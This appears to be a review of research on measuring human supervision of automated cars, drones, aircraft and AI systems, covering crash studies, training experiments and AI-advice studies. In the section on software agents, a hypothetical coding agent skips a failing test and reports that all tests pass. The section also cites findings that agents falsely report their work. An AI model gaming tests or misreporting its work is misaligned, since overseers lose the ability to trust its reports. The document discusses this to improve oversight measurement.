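*Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports three experiments, with 30, 16 and 60 drivers. The well-known crash rate of 28% comes from the 76 drivers in the second and third. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of those 76 drivers and worked out when each one reacted.

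The researchers explained the driver's job in written instructions in the second experiment and in classroom training in the third. In both, they said that the driver had to supervise continuously and could steer or brake at any time, and they gave examples of situations the driver would have to handle, including objects in the lane.

Drivers also got reminders to watch the road. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's eyes on video and timed glances away from the road. Long or repeated glances brought up a message on the instrument panel, and drivers who ignored it got a more insistent one, for example with a sound. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel.

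The automated car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble. It then came over a crest, and a stationary object, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car, came into view 206 metres (about 11 seconds) ahead. About three seconds later the vehicle in front hid the object again. When that vehicle swerved out of the lane, the object was only 60 metres (about three seconds) away. The automated car didn't brake or give a warning. Pipkorn (2020) notes in *The automation effect* that vehicles often cut out like this in everyday traffic, but that critical cases are rare enough to surprise drivers.

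The time a driver has to respond depends on what counts as the first sign of the problem. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 24 metres to stop. She has about nine seconds to start braking if the count starts at the first view of the object, but less than two if it starts at the swerve. Steering round the object would allow her a little longer.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, although all but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 had braked, ten never started to steer, and seven never even touched the wheel.

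In the third experiment, the typical driver looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but didn't start to steer until about 1.5 seconds before. Some of that delay was reasonable, because the vehicle in front hid the object for most of it. But a single reaction time would be misleading here, because whether these drivers seem quick or slow depends on whether it is measured to the first sign of surprise or to the first movement of the wheel.

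| Part of supervision | Evidence | Result for drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Training beforehand, questions afterwards | Told of the limits, but may not have believed or remembered them |
| Prediction | 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act | Failed, by their own account |
| Attention | Video of the eyes | Gaze held during the event, but often not before it |
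| Intervention | Steering, braking and collisions | Failed |

### Did expectation cause the crashes?

The original researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed hadn't understood that they needed to act. This is the most natural reading of the results, and the drivers' own accounts support it. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 77% of those who crashed either didn't realise they needed to act or realised it too late.

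The drivers' trust ratings also seem to fit. After the event, each driver rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. The researchers classed 46 drivers as high in trust, 26 as low and four as in between. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. High-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time as low-trust drivers but started to steer about 0.8 seconds later. It looks as if both groups noticed the problem equally early and the high-trust drivers then waited for the car to deal with it.

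This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the crash may have influenced the trust rating, rather than trust causing the crash. A driver who has just hit something in front of a researcher has a reason to say that she was relying on the car, and one who has just swerved may conclude that she can't have trusted it much. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the relationship as an association.

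The high-trust group also included everyone who crashed, which made its average steering time later. Among drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust put their hands on the wheel and steered only slightly later than those with low trust. High trust alone can't explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. The high-trust drivers who crashed tended to look surprised later than those who didn't, which suggests that some of them were slower to notice the problem, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028, against a threshold of 0.01).

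Drivers may have been less attentive than the reminders made them seem. The earlier work on predicting these crashes found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead during the half-hour drive. Just before the object came into view, an average of about 70% of those who went on to crash were looking at the road, compared with 86% of the others. Both groups watched the object once it was visible. A researcher who measured gaze only during the emergency would therefore conclude that attention was fine, despite the lapses earlier in the drive.

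Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation that connects these findings. As a car approaches an object, the object's image on the driver's retina grows, and a driver who is following the situation moment by moment reacts when it grows faster than she expects. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before reacting. One who has stopped following the situation closely may have no expectation to compare the growth with, and will need time to form one. The two would look much the same on video, staring ahead and doing nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues concede that sorting drivers by trust doesn't distinguish these two kinds of driver.

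The results therefore rule out some explanations for the crashes but don't establish one. The drivers who crashed were facing the right way, and many already had their hands on the wheel, so reaching for it wasn't the main difficulty. The remaining explanations are a wrong expectation, a late realisation or a mixture of the two, which may have differed from driver to driver. A researcher could learn more by giving another group the same half-hour drive, then showing them a film of the event that stops at the swerve and asking what the car will do. Because this group wouldn't have crashed, their answers couldn't be excuses for crashing.

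### How far the Volvo results apply elsewhere

Hitting a rubbish bag isn't necessarily a mistake, because swerving to avoid one can be more dangerous. If drivers had reasoned this way, they should have hit the bag more often than the car, but 13 of 46 drivers (28%) hit the bag and 8 of 30 (27%) hit the car. However, the drivers knew they were in a study, and some may have recognised that the car was a dummy or assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

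The drivers were Volvo employees, so they may have trusted the car more than other people would, which would make the crash rate too high. They may also have known more about cars, which would make it too low. The results don't show which effect was larger. The researchers on the original study also worked for Volvo, but the main finding was unfavorable to supervised automation.

Each driver met only one surprise, so nobody knows whether the 21 who crashed would crash again. The sample of 76 drivers is also too small to estimate the crash rate precisely; the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 39%.

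The small numbers matter most for the finding about hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that drivers responded in the same way with or without the requirement. But with so few drivers, the crash rate with the requirement could plausibly be anything from 17 percentage points lower to 25 points higher than the rate without it. The experiment shows that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent these crashes, but it can't rule out that holding the wheel makes some difference. Pipkorn and colleagues say that it might help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

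### Cars, drones and a vibrating vest

The pilots and drivers each supervised one vehicle of a familiar kind. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared supervision of a car and a drone. The 18 participants were postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35.

In each trial, a simulated car or drone travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles approached it from different directions. They could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions around the drone, at three heights. Participants learned about them from camera views on screens, from a vest that vibrated at the spot matching each vehicle's position, or from both. They then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in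 what order. After each of 18 trials, they rated their awareness with SART and their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is.

Average awareness fell from 23.5 with the car to 19.7 with the drone, and workload rose. Workload hardly changed between displays, but participants rated their awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone.

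Wang and colleagues describe a stable link between awareness and workload, but much of it arises because SART subtracts demand from the score. Between the car and the drone, higher demand lowered the average score by 4.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 1.8, while participants' sense that they had more attention available raised it by 2.6. Without the demand ratings, the score would have gone up slightly.

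The direct evidence for the link is the correlation between ratings of demand and workload, which was between 0.55 and 0.90 in all six combinations of vehicle and display. But participants rated how demanding the task was on both questionnaires, one straight after the other. The correlations therefore show that participants answered consistently, but are weak evidence about whether people know less about what is going on when they are busy. The ratings of understanding are better evidence of that, and they fell when people switched from the car to the drone.

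| Part of supervision | Evidence | Drone compared with car | Vest compared with screens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Rated understanding | Lower | Clearly higher only when the screens were on too |
| Prediction | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attention | Rated supply of attention | Higher | No clear change |
| Intervention | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately participants identified where the vehicles came from, although they had the participants' answers and the simulator held the correct ones. Accuracy might have disagreed with the ratings. If people wearing the vest felt more aware but made more mistakes, the vest would be a hazard, whereas if they also made fewer mistakes, the case for it would be much stronger.

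The comparison also favours the vest, because the simulator supplied it with the position of every vehicle, while participants using the screens had to find the approaching vehicles in four camera views. A vest on a real supervisor could only pass on what the machine had detected. It wouldn't vibrate for the car behind the van, and an operator who relied on the vest might be less likely to look.

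The researchers acknowledge other limits. The vibrations were more complicated for the drone because they also had to convey height, so the difference between vehicles is partly a difference between displays. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer and didn't have to stop anything.

### Fixing one part at a time

Adding measures helped in the studies of pilots and drivers, but researchers still had several possible explanations for the failures. An experiment can rule some out by giving people one thing they may have lacked and testing whether they then succeed.

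An experiment could show half of the pilots "will not descend" in place of VNAV ALT, in the same size and colour. If those pilots corrected the mode much more often than the others, they must have been reading the display, and the others must have been reading it too without knowing what VNAV ALT meant. If both groups did equally badly, the pilots were probably not taking in the display at all, and teaching them about the modes wouldn't help much.

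Pipkorn and colleagues propose adding a warning to the same event and predict that drivers would respond earlier. But a warning could work either by making drivers notice the object or by telling them that the car won't deal with it. An experiment could separate these effects by playing a plain tone to some drivers when the object first comes into view, the words "car will not brake" to others, and nothing to the rest. If the tone worked as well as the words, the drivers' main problem was noticing the object, whereas if only the words worked, it was what they expected the car to do.

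Such an experiment would need many people, because each can be surprised only once. If 28% of drivers crash without a warning, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% requires about 74 drivers in each group. Three groups would need more than 220 drivers, about three times as many as in the two Volvo experiments from which the 28% comes.

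## How the skill of supervising differs from monitoring

In most of the experiments described so far, the automation is already running when the test begins, and the participant has to notice a problem and respond. These experiments test two of Sheridan's five functions, monitoring and intervening, but not planning, teaching or learning, which affect how many problems arise.

Suppose Marta and Nils each supervise six delivery robots in the same part of town. Before her shift, Marta routes her robots away from a street where vans often park. They meet two dangerous crossings, and she catches one. Nils leaves the routes alone, so his robots meet ten dangerous crossings, and he catches eight. Nils has the better hit rate, 80% against 50%, but two of his robots roll into danger and only one of Marta's does. A researcher who had fixed the routes in advance would have missed Marta's skill at choosing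 safer ones.

### Making the rest of the work visible

Each of the five functions leaves some trace that a researcher can record.

| Function | What a skilled operator does | What a researcher can record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets limits before the shift, such as no crossings on the street with the vans | Dangerous crossings avoided, and the delay this causes |
| Teaching | Tells the robots exactly what to do when something blocks their view | How often simulated robots do what she intended at crossings she hasn't seen |
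| Monitoring | Decides which robots she can leave unwatched for now | Whether failures occur among the robots she chose to ignore |
| Intervening | Chooses between pausing a robot, steering it and giving it a new instruction | What happens to that robot and the other five, compared with simulations of the alternatives |
| Learning | Changes the next day's limits after a near miss | Whether the change covers similar cases, such as a hedge, without stopping safe crossings |

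Most of these measures need a second one to balance them. An operator who bans every crossing avoids all the dangerous ones, but her robots deliver nothing. Some measures also require asking the operator what she intends. If she doesn't look at robot 2 for four minutes while it waits on a doorstep, we can't tell from the log whether she decided to leave it or forgot about it. She could mark the robots she plans to ignore, but this might make her plan more carefully than usual.

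Some researchers define monitoring more broadly. Billman, Mumaw and Feary's *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* (2020) describes it as part of supervisory control but "much more than a scan pattern". In their account, a pilot asks a question about the flight, gathers evidence to answer it and works out whether anyone needs to act. This definition includes some of the thinking behind an intervention, but leaves out most of the planning beforehand and any changes to the plan afterwards.

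### What expert drivers do

Researchers can look for the signs of skill in people who judge driving for a living. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied eight professional assessors who train examiners for the Dutch licensing authority. Each assessor sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in the front imitated a level 3 system in real traffic jams. The assessors thought aloud during the drive.

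The assessors received 54 non-urgent take-over requests and 34 urgent ones. They also took over 43 times without a request, for example because the car had left a large gap and was holding up other traffic. In these cases the automation hadn't failed, and they were judging whether it was driving well enough.

The researchers used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, and based on these proposed four things for a driving test to assess. A candidate should check all round the car when taking over, look for the reason behind a request, take over voluntarily when the car doesn't fit in with the traffic, and confirm which mode is on. The researchers see continuous engagement as the basis for all four.

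This is a sensible starting list, but it comes from what eight experts did and said. Nobody scored their supervision or compared them with weaker supervisors, so the study can't show which of these habits improve supervision. Talking aloud may also have made the assessors more analytical than usual. Some of the results partly reflect how the experimenters ran the drives. The experimenters could issue requests at random, so some requests had no reason for the assessors to find. Assessors took over voluntarily more often with the two experimenters who tended to let awkward situations develop.

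The assessors kept watching the road even though the researchers had told them they didn't need to. One of them attributed this to his profession. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that examiners should expect the same of candidates. But supervising also includes deciding what not to watch. A driver who reads while a level 3 car handles a traffic jam, and who responds promptly to a takeover request, is using the car as its designers intended but might fail a test that applied this standard. The researchers also acknowledge that a Dutch driving exam, at about 30 minutes, is too short to show whether a candidate can stay attentive through a long automated drive.

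### Training people to supervise

If supervising is a skill, people should be able to learn it. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) gave 19 first officers from a large American airline an hour of training between two sessions in a Boeing 737 simulator. The first officers monitored while a captain flew. They didn't know that the captain was working with the researchers and making deliberate mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode or asking for the flaps when the aircraft was going too fast. These mistakes, equipment faults and awkward instructions from air traffic control made up 15 problems over four flights. Each problem had an observable correct response, usually telling the captain about it, and the researchers scored how well the first officer dealt with it, normally from 1 to 4.

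The training taught pilots to keep asking what they most needed to know next, compare the evidence with what they expected, and tell the other pilot what they found. The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. Pilots dealt with more of the problems successfully after training, but no faster.

The study had no control group, so practice in the first session could explain some or all of the improvement. The pilots also returned to the same simulator with a captain they had just seen make several mistakes, which would make anyone more watchful.

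Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues examined the same pilots' eye movements during four of the problems in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*. Pilots who handled a problem successfully seemed to look more at the display relevant to it. But an initial analysis found no difference in gaze before and after training, so a researcher with only the gaze data could have concluded that nothing had changed. The training hadn't tried to change where pilots looked, and the comparison of successful and unsuccessful pilots was exploratory.

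In a follow-up study, *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (Billman, Corry and colleagues, 2025), 38 airline pilots took an online tutorial. Their average score on a multiple-choice test rose from 53.9% to 80.0% after a gap of two days, and all but one of them improved. They gained most on ideas from the tutorial that were probably new to them. The researchers have yet to test whether this learning helps the pilots in a simulator. An experiment reported in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* gives some reason for caution, because training of this kind did not by itself produce the hoped-for behaviours and sometimes produced the opposite.

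In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) taught 11 drivers a routine called CHAT (check, assess, take over), while a comparison group of 13 read a manual like those that come with current cars. Both groups had 15 minutes for this. Both then used a simulated level 3 car, which drove itself for about ten minutes before giving them 60 seconds' notice to prepare to take over. During those 60 seconds, another car drove right behind them.

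| Measure | CHAT training | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average mirror checks while the car drove itself | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Average mirror checks between the notice and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Average time from the notice to the first driving-related glance | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

These are large differences for such a short course. But the course had told drivers to check their mirrors, and the researchers judged who had seen the car behind from where drivers looked, so the results mostly show that drivers followed the instructions. Drivers didn't have to respond to the car behind, because it dropped back as soon as they took control. How well people drove after taking over did not differ between the groups. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the take-over was ordinary and the course hadn't taught vehicle control.

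Practical training may have the reverse effect. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, describe an earlier study in which drivers who had practised taking over did so faster than drivers who had learned from written materials or a tutorial, but did not look around any better. If both results hold up, knowing what to check and taking control quickly are separate parts of the skill, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

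### Ability and skill

Some people may supervise better because of abilities they already have. To find out how much these abilities matter, Schnebelen and colleagues gave drivers nine tests of memory, attention, planning and coordination, and asked about their age and driving experience. In a simulated level 3 car, the drivers read a text until the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. They had eight seconds to take over and avoid it, with two faster cars coming up in the next lane. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 63 avoided a collision.

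The best statistical model used five of 15 measures and classified 70.79% of the drivers correctly. Predicting success for everyone would have been right 56% of the time. The model was more accurate for drivers who succeeded (50 of 63 correct) than for those who failed (30 of 50). If an employer had used it to choose supervisors, 20 of the 70 people accepted would have crashed, and 13 of the 43 rejected would have avoided a crash.

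The strongest predictor was spatial working memory, which the researchers tested by asking people to repeat a sequence of squares on a grid. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a movement they had begun were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been concentrating harder on the reading.

The model would probably be less accurate with new drivers, for the same reason as the algorithm for predicting test-track crashes. The researchers chose its five measures by comparing all 32,767 possible combinations on the same 113 people. They checked the model against randomly shuffled data, but shuffled only the five measures they had already chosen, so the check doesn't account for how much searching so many combinations could have raised the accuracy by chance.

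Each driver also took over in an emergency only once, and no test of ability could predict an outcome that depended on luck.

### Telling a skill from a lucky session

Suppose 12 operators each catch 60% of failures in the long run. In a session with 10 staged failures, each has about a 17% chance of catching eight or more, and about the same chance of catching four or fewer. On average, two of the 12 will look excellent and two will look poor, although all 12 are equally good. If their employer retrains the two who did badly, those two will probably do better next time even if the training is useless.

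Better evidence of a skill would come from four tests:

- **Repeatability:** operators who do well with one set of failures also do well with another set of similar difficulty.
- **Transfer:** they can deal with unfamiliar failures. An operator who has practised with parked vans might face a robot that misreads temporary traffic lights.
- **Retention:** they can still do it weeks or months later.
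- **Improvement with practice:** they get better with practice, and by more than people who take the same tests without practising in between.

The last test helps separate skill from ability. Good working memory could make someone's results repeatable, but a few weeks at the robots' controls probably wouldn't improve that memory much.

| Study | Repeatability | Transfer | Retention | Improvement with practice |
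|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues, assessors | No | No | No | No |
| Billman and colleagues, simulator | Partly | Partly | No | Not separately from training |
| Billman and colleagues, online | No | To new questions only | Two days | Not separately from training |
| Shaw and colleagues, CHAT | No | No | No | No |
| Schnebelen and colleagues, abilities | No | No | No | No |

The simulator study offers the best evidence of repeatability. Pilots who scored well before training tended to score well afterwards. This correlation is reported as significant but without a figure; with 19 pilots, it must have been at least about 0.46. Pilots with low scores before training improved more (correlation −0.57), but bad luck in the first session would produce some of that pattern too. The study tested transfer only in part, because the flights after training went to a different airport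 but involved mostly the same types of problems as those before.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervisors may also lose skills they once had. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can take away the practice people need in order to intervene. Designers automate what they know how to and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. To take over, a person needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what is wrong.

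Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly. Bainbridge cites studies of industrial plant operators asked to bring a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made the process swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one.

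Taking over is also likely to be harder than the old routine work. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's observation that something has probably gone wrong by the time a person has to step in, so the situation may call for unusual actions. The person therefore needs more skill than before, despite having had less practice.

Suppose our operator used to steer robots across every road by hand, but now does so about once a month, always when a robot is stuck somewhere awkward. Newer staff may be worse off if they have no old skill to fall back on. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that some people monitor systems they never worked with by hand. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) still suggested research on these problems more than thirty years after Bainbridge's paper.

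The argument is convincing, but the studies in this section provide only indirect evidence of skill loss. In the study of individual abilities, people who drove more kilometres each year were more likely to take over successfully, but how long they had held a licence was not a useful predictor. This is consistent with recent practice mattering more than older practice, although people who drive a lot may differ in other ways.

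Before training in the NASA simulator study, pilots with more hours in cockpits with computer displays tended to be worse at noticing and dealing with problems (correlation −0.42). The correlation was not statistically significant, and hours were one of seven characteristics that the researchers compared with performance. If the correlation is real, it could be a sign that long experience with automation weakens a pilot's skills, though it doesn't show how well the pilots fly by hand. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list skill loss among drivers of level 3 cars as a question for future research.

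### Do supervisors need the old skills?

One reply to Bainbridge is that supervising may need different skills from manual work, so losing some manual skills needn't matter. In the NASA simulator, the right response was usually to speak up. Our operator can stop a robot with a button, and if the robots can always stop safely, she hardly needs to know how to steer one. But a driver with eight seconds to get round a stationary vehicle still needs to steer well.

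The new skills are harder to specify. Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors, who could not name any specific new skills for operating automated cars and thought that existing ones would probably be enough, but agreed that drivers' behaviour and expectations needed to improve. Even in aviation, Billman, Baron and Mumaw write that the knowledge and skills pilots need to manage and monitor an automated flight path "are not well understood or specified".

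Manual work may also teach people things they need as supervisors. An operator who has steered a robot past a van using only its cameras knows how little the cameras show. She could perhaps learn the same thing from a film or a simulator. A researcher could test this by training one group through manual work and another with a film or simulator, then staging the same failures for both.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues want drivers to demonstrate basic driving and supervising skills before they may use a level 3 system, as pilots learn to fly by hand before they use advanced autopilots. This requirement seems wise while cars still hand control back to people at speed. But it only ensures that drivers start with these skills, and Bainbridge worries about what happens to them after years of disuse.

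### What one test can't see

A single test measures how good someone is on the day, not whether they are getting better or worse. Suppose two operators both score 80% on a test of steering robots by hand, but a year earlier one scored 60% and the other 95%. The second operator probably needs more practice, which you couldn't tell from the latest scores alone.

Different parts of the skill can also change in opposite directions. Shaw and colleagues describe their group's 2019 study, in which people commuted in a simulated level 3 car for a week. At first they swerved and varied their speed in the ten seconds after taking over. Their control generally improved during the week, but they put less effort into keeping track of their surroundings and carried on with other activities for longer. Whether they seemed to be better supervisors on the last day than on the first would have depended on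 whether the test measured vehicle control or attention.

The drivers who learned the CHAT routine attended only one session, so nobody knows whether their 38 mirror checks would also have declined over a week of uneventful drives.

Testing people repeatedly can slow the loss of skill that researchers want to measure, because each test gives them some of the practice that automation has taken away. An operator who steers a robot by hand in a test every month may keep a skill that her untested colleagues lose. Researchers can avoid this by testing different people at different times. They might randomly assign operators to a first test after one month or after 12, and have half of each group steer by hand for an hour a week until then. If skill fades without practice, the operators who only monitor should do worse at 12 months than at one, and the difference should be smaller among those who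 practise.

The failures used in the tests would need to be equally difficult, and the robots would need to run the same software. If each operator faced one failure, the study would need more than 300 operators in total across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share who handle the failure correctly. The study would take a year.

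## Measuring the supervision of AI advice and software agents

Suppose the company that makes the delivery robots decides to fix the problem with parked vans. One of its developers, Priya, asks an AI coding agent to change the software so that a robot treats any lane it can't see as occupied. The agent works for two hours, edits 14 files and reports that all the tests pass. It doesn't mention that the test with the van kept failing until the agent set the software to skip it.

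Priya is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, but her supervision is harder to measure than the robot operator's. Nearly everything she can know about the agent comes as text, including its plan, its commands and the files it has changed, whereas the robot operator can watch the street. The task lasts hours, and she may have two other agents working on other jobs at the same time. There are many acceptable ways to write the code, so a researcher can't check what she accepts against a single correct answer. AI advice is simpler because the system gives one answer at a time, but a doctor who follows it may not learn for months whether it was right.

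The four parts of supervision still apply, though some of the measures need replacing.

### What the supervisor knows and expects

Questionnaires about how a system works also suit AI advice and software agents, provided they cover what people take as evidence of success. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct. A researcher would probably learn more about Priya from a true-or-false statement about that belief than from one about the agent's menus. The answer key will go out of date even faster than one for a car, because an agent's behaviour depends on the model, its permissions and any standing instructions from the developer.

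Freeze probes are easy to arrange because a researcher can pause most software agents without harm. The researcher could then hide the screen and ask Priya which files the agent has changed and which of her requirements no test covers. The correct answers have to come from the record of commands and files, not from the agent's own summary. About one in ten of the agent failures catalogued in *Babysitting AI Agents* was a false report of what the agent had done. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user during a long task. It would also be useful to ask Priya about such choices.

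Hiding the screen would also test Priya's memory for 14 file names that are normally one click away, so SPAM, which leaves the screen on, is probably fairer.

Tests of prediction also work for software agents if the questions are about events rather than exact steps. For example, Priya could read the agent's plan and estimate the chance that it will alter a test. However, the same agent may act differently when it gets the same task twice. Suppose a researcher runs the task 20 times and the agent alters a test in six of them. The best possible forecast is 30%, but its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Researchers should therefore compare forecasters' scores with the best achievable score for those tasks instead of with zero.

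### Attention to text

As in a cockpit, an eye tracker can show which window Priya is looking at but not whether she is taking it in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze and other signals reveal good supervision. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the task's checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

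Overall, people made fewer eye fixations per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the task where they fixed it. Heart and breathing measures from a watch didn't distinguish the outcomes. Time distinguished them better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so longer task times are partly a result of good supervision.

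People's confidence in the code did not reliably indicate whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues learned most by reconstructing what people did with each defect.

| Step | Tasks reaching it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
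| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two more tasks, people fixed the defect another way. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. Many people reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and would have looked diligent in an activity log. In five tasks, people produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, like the pilots who looked at the wrong mode and left it on.

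This scoring method requires researchers to know where the defect is, and the results depend heavily on which defects they choose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Their success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier code had turned out. As with staged failures in cars, people who learn that the system has failed are no longer typical users.

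The fan-out formula still works for several agents at once, but it can give a higher number when supervision is worse. If each agent can work alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review, Priya can manage (40 + 10) / 10 = 5 agents. If she skims the work in two minutes instead, the formula gives (40 + 2) / 2 = 21. Researchers need to decide how thorough a review must be before they measure how long it takes. Neglect time is also hard to define, because an agent that misreads its instructions in the second minute may spend the other 38 producing useless code that looks fine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats allocating attention, rather than issuing commands, as the central problem in overseeing agents.

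### Interventions without a deadline

Reaction time matters much less for Priya than for the robot operator. If the agent asks permission before running a command, it waits for her answer, so she sets her own time budget. For the skipped test, her time budget lasts until the company installs the software on its robots. Speed matters mainly when an agent is about to do something irreversible without asking, such as deleting customer records.

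A better measure is whether she catches the problem before it does harm, and how much work she has to redo. Researchers also need to record why she stepped in. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people steer agents to add their own preferences and knowledge as well as to fix errors, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent has failed.

### Physicians and a failing AI

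To measure how well people supervise AI advice, researchers can use cases whose correct answers they already know and vary how often the system is right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its answers so that it got worse over four blocks of ten recordings.

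| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Schlicker and colleagues expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help people reject bad advice. It also measured how accurate physicians were alone, and that accuracy didn't decline significantly across the four blocks. Tiredness therefore can't easily explain why they did worse with the AI.

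Cognitive forcing, which had physicians judge before seeing the advice, did not help. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% correct, and those who saw the advice first got 65%. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points, so the gap is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.037).

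After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

The physicians got no feedback on their answers, so they had to judge the AI by how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would expect to agree with the AI on 7.4 recordings out of ten in the first block, 5.6 in the second, 5 in the third and 2 in the fourth. She could easily miss the early decline, but eight disagreements in ten should be hard to overlook. If she realised that the AI was always wrong about a yes-or-no question, she could use its advice by giving the opposite answer every time.

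Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Results from the group that judged first support this, because their confidence before seeing the advice fell even though their accuracy didn't. There is less support for the claim that confidence fell faster than trust. Over the whole experiment, physicians' confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 out of 5, and their trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Trust ratings varied more between physicians, so a fall in trust would take longer to reach statistical significance.

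The last block is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. And the system's collapse within 40 cases is unusual. A decline from 96% to 90% over a year would be more realistic and presumably harder to notice.

The physicians' experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 of them were past their residency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which experience did matter. Wrong advice cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

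Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. The choice between these standards matters. In the first block, the physicians did worse than the AI, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than they would have without it.

### Watching developers and asking them what went wrong

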